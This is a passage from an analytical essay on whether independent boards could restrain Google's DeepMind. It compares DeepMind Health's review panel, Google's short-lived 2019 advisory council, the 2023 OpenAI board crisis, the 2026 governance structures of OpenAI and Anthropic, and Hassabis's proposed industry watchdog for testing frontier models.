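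## Whether an independent board could have restrained Google

No independent board ever governed DeepMind's work on AGI, so the evidence for how one might have behaved comes from other bodies. DeepMind and Google each set up a panel of outside advisers, while OpenAI had a board with the legal power to fire its chief executive.

### The health review panel

DeepMind announced an Independent Review Panel in February 2016, when it launched DeepMind Health. The panel examined the division's work with the National Health Service (NHS), mainly Streams, an app that alerted hospital staff to patients with acute kidney injury. Its nine reviewers did not have to sign non-disclosure agreements. They could hire outside experts they chose at DeepMind's expense, and they used this power to commission a legal opinion and a security audit. DeepMind required only that they publish an annual report. In its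 second report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) called the arrangement "very unusual and brave" for a commercial company. Hetan Shah, the director of the Royal Statistical Society, said in comments collected by the Science Media Centre that other companies with sensitive data should do the same.

The panel had no power to stop anything, and DeepMind controlled its membership. Under terms agreed in 2018, the panel's chair and a representative of DeepMind Health would nominate new reviewers, but DeepMind's head of applied AI would make the final decision. Each reviewer would receive £6,157 a year. DeepMind had created the panel voluntarily and could close it at any time.

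The panel's 2018 report was fairly gentle, though Mallaby judges the panel unfavourably. The reviewers did write that it was "hardly surprising" that the public questioned the motives of a company so close to Google, but they were discussing growing distrust of technology companies after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had exploited Facebook users' data. They did not believe DeepMind Health had a hidden profit motive, and urged it to publish its business model so that people would not assume it had one. They also praised its work with patients and noted that it had dealt with the security weaknesses their audit found.

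The most important question from DeepMind Health's independent reviewers was whether Alphabet could order the division to break its promises. They also asked how much a new chief executive could undo, and recommended that the division look for ways to make its public commitments survive a change of leadership or a decision by its owners. In *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, King (2018) welcomed the panel's "robust challenges" and promised more user testing, a more diverse patient group and clearer explanations of the hospital contracts, but did not mention any protection against Alphabet.

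Five months later, Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* that the Streams team would join Google. The panel closed as a result. A company spokesperson said the panel had been a governance structure for a UK entity and was unlikely to suit a global effort, according to *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data also halts independent*, BIIA's repost of a Financial Times article. Julia Powles, a researcher at New York University's law school, said the move proved that DeepMind's promise to keep health data away from Google was meaningless without a contract. The hospitals' contracts still restricted what Google could do with the data, but no contract had promised that DeepMind Health would stay separate from Google, the protection the reviewers had asked for.

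### Brin's objection to outsiders

According to Mallaby, Sergey Brin objected to independent oversight because outsiders would use the platform to build their own reputations. The worry is reasonable, because an outside reviewer who makes a dramatic accusation gets public attention, while the company bears the consequences of any mistake. A member of an AGI board might also be tempted to publicise a dispute involving commercial secrets.

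The health panel does little to support Brin's view. Its members could speak freely, and Suleyman and King (2017) wrote in *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health* that DeepMind had looked for people who "could be angry and critical". Yet when Google absorbed the division, the panel's former chair, Julian Huppert, told the Financial Times he was confident that Google would handle patients' data judiciously. Someone who wanted attention could easily have attacked Google instead. But this is only one panel, and its members had less at stake than directors of a company close to AGI would have had.

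An obvious reply to Brin is that a panel that only praises its host is no check on it, but a critical panel is not much of a check either if the host can ignore it. DeepMind accepted the reviewers' advice on security, patient engagement and publishing contracts, none of which threatened Alphabet's control, but it did not act on the one recommendation that would have limited its owner. Concern for reputation could be useful on a board with real votes, because a director who would be ashamed of approving a dangerous system has a reason to resist pressure from the company paying for the board.

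Google's own external advisory council failed for a different reason. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) announced its eight members on 26 March 2019, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the former diplomat William Burns. They were to meet four times that year to discuss subjects such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. The council's job was to offer "a diverse set of perspectives" to inform Google's work, according to its founding document (Google, 2019). 9to5Google (2019) reported that Google's senior executives would continue to decide the most difficult cases.

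One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than two thousand Google employees signed a letter demanding her removal because of her positions on transgender people and immigrants. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, declined his seat. On 4 April, nine days after announcing the council and before it had met, Google ended it by adding a note to the same web page.

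The outsiders therefore had no time to use the council for their own ends, which Brin had feared they would do. The dispute was over Google's choice of members. DeepMind's founders could have had similar trouble with their own candidates, since Barack Obama and Al Gore are prominent Democrats. A company can quickly abandon an advisory council, but Google would have found it harder to dissolve a board if outsiders had held some of the votes needed to do so.

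### The OpenAI board's decision to dismiss Altman

The health panel and the 2019 council could only advise, so what happened to them is weak evidence of what a board with legal power would have done. OpenAI's board had that power because it ran the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI's commercial company, and its directors chose their own successors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the company but had no seat on the board. No investor could dismiss the directors or dissolve the board.

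On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave few details. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Within five days the board agreed to bring Altman back. Of the four directors who had voted against him, only Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora, stayed on the board.

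OpenAI's directors kept their full legal authority throughout the dispute over Sam Altman's firing, but they gave way because the company would have been worth little without its staff, and Microsoft had the money and computers to employ them. Google could have put even more pressure on an independent DeepMind, because it would have supplied most of the money under the 2018 term sheet and DeepMind's researchers could have moved to Google Brain. If DeepMind's board had refused to release a system, Google might have hired the people who built it and asked them to build another, within the limits of their contracts and DeepMind's intellectual property.

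But DeepMind's staff, unlike OpenAI's, might have sided with the board. OpenAI's employees supported a popular chief executive against directors whom most of them hardly knew, and many expected to profit from a planned share sale. At DeepMind, the popular leaders were the founders, who wanted the board. If Google had tried to force a release that Hassabis and the independent directors opposed, many researchers would probably have supported Hassabis. If the independent directors had tried to restrain the founders, they would have been in much the same position as OpenAI's directors. OpenAI's crisis is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that the independent directors could have controlled the founders than that the two groups together could have resisted Google.

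### Control of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. Its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and its business became a public benefit corporation, an American type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose. The foundation received about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%, but the foundation's shares carry special rights that let it appoint and remove all of the company's directors.

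The foundation's directors still choose their own successors. Changing the company's charter requires approval from its board, which the foundation appoints, and from its shareholders. Delaware law would also normally require the foundation's consent to any change that weakened its special rights. Delaware's attorney general, who had to review the plan because it affected a charity, obtained further protections. A safety committee of the foundation can stop the release of a model, and on questions of safety the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits.

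DeepMind's founders never publicly specified a power as clear as this veto. The veto's weakness is that nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure began. A director who had approved a product for the company would have found it awkward to oppose it for the foundation.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is also a public benefit corporation, but it divides control between a trust and its founders. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the structure set out in the company's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single share that elects a majority of the board. The trust has five seats, one of them vacant, and its trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman. Another share, held by a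 company the seven co-founders own, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, including the election of the remaining directors. If most of the founders can't agree, that share follows the votes of the public shareholders. It disappears once their company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

The trust took time to use its power. Anthropic did not announce until April 2026 that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority, almost three years after it first described the trust. The trustees also have no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). If they thought a model was too dangerous to release, they could advise the board against releasing it, but to force a change they would have to replace directors and rely on the new ones to stop the release.

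Anthropic's trust has control of the board with no expiry date, but the trustees don't have final authority over the rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees, who hold their own class of voting shares, agree. He expects the trust to take over once enough founders leave, though he considers it better suited to good governance in general than to AI safety. The legal duty to serve the public also leaves room for judgement. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy professor at Cornell, said in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press report, that the "real test" would come when the public benefit became costly.

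Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is a subsidiary of a larger company, so their structures are not evidence of what Google would have accepted for DeepMind. Google does hold shares in Anthropic that carry no votes except where the law requires them, so it has been willing to own part of an AI laboratory it does not control. But Google had never owned Anthropic, whereas at DeepMind it would have had to give up votes it already held.

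Both structures also make it harder to believe Google's 2015 claim that an independent board was legally impossible, at least as a general statement. Under UK law, DeepMind could have set up something similar by issuing one share to an outside trust, with the sole right to appoint a majority of the directors. Under the Companies Act 2006, Alphabet could not have changed that right without the trust's consent, unless DeepMind's articles of association provided another way. Alphabet could still have voted to dismiss a director, but the trust could have reappointed the same person. The obstacle was that DeepMind would have needed Alphabet's agreement to issue the share.

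### Influence from inside Google

Hassabis no longer thinks such a board would have worked. He told Mallaby that in a crisis the board "probably wouldn't do the right thing", and that he could do more for safety through his influence inside Google. Suleyman had also come to prefer control by Google to control by six trustees.

OpenAI's crisis gives this view some support, since its directors made a major decision without preparing their staff or investors and reversed it within days. Hassabis's career also supports it. In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain and put him in charge of both. As head of a separate DeepMind, he would have had no authority over the systems Google built for itself.

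Influence of this kind depends on what the person wants and on whether they keep the job. Military work is one test of it. DeepMind's founders obtained a ban on military uses of their technology in 2014, and in 2018 Google adopted principles that barred it from using AI to develop weapons, as NDTV reported in 2019. Google removed that pledge in February 2025. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement with James Manyika, a senior Google executive. They argued that democracies should lead the development of AI and that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together to support national security.

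Hassabis may have changed his mind about military work, or he may have lost an argument and defended the result. In either case, his position inside Google did not preserve the commitment. A board might not have preserved it either, because the founders had never agreed on clear limits for weapons, and independent directors might have found the case for helping democracies persuasive. But if the ban had been in the articles of an independent DeepMind, its members would have had to vote to remove it, whereas Google could change its principles without a vote by anyone outside the company.

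Hassabis became chairman of Google DeepMind in August 2026 and gave up its daily management. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis told staff that Hassabis would also be Alphabet's chief scientist and would continue to lead its drug discovery company, Isomorphic Labs. Koray Kavukcuoglu, a DeepMind researcher for 13 years, took charge of Google DeepMind and its Gemini models and reports to Pichai. Hassabis wrote that he had chosen to step back to concentrate on "the big picture" as AGI approached. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* adds that employees had been pushing back against the company, several leading researchers had left for competitors, and the Gemini 3.5 Pro model was months late.

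The change did not give Pichai a new legal power, since Hassabis had also reported to him. As Alphabet's chief scientist, Hassabis may even have more influence over its general policy on AGI, and Pichai wrote that he could not imagine a better person to shape it. But Hassabis now advises the people who build Gemini and no longer manages them. The announcement gives him no veto over releasing a model he considers unsafe, and if he and Kavukcuoglu disagree, Pichai can decide. Suleyman's influence inside Google was even less durable, because he left in 2022. When independent directors resign, their successors inherit the board's powers.

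### Hassabis's proposal for an outside watchdog

A month before he stepped back, Hassabis proposed oversight that did not depend on his position. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* describes a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. AI companies would fund the body, and most of its board would be independent. The companies would at first submit their most advanced models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew.

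This seems to contradict his doubts about boards, but the watchdog would avoid two of the problems DeepMind's founders faced. Its authority would eventually come from the government, so Google could not cancel it by dropping a term sheet or dismissing directors. It would oversee every leading laboratory, including those that release their models openly, so Google would not lose ground to competitors by obeying it. Its independent members would also have a majority, unlike those on the 3-3-3 board.

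The companies would pay for the body that judged them, and any of them could refuse to take part until the tests became compulsory. Hassabis wanted the body to begin work before the end of 2026 and said that the Trump administration's response had been "very positive". The proposed tests would also give it less authority over AGI than the founders had sought. Even if a model passed every test, Google alone would decide, within the law, whether to use it for advertising, surveillance or weapons.
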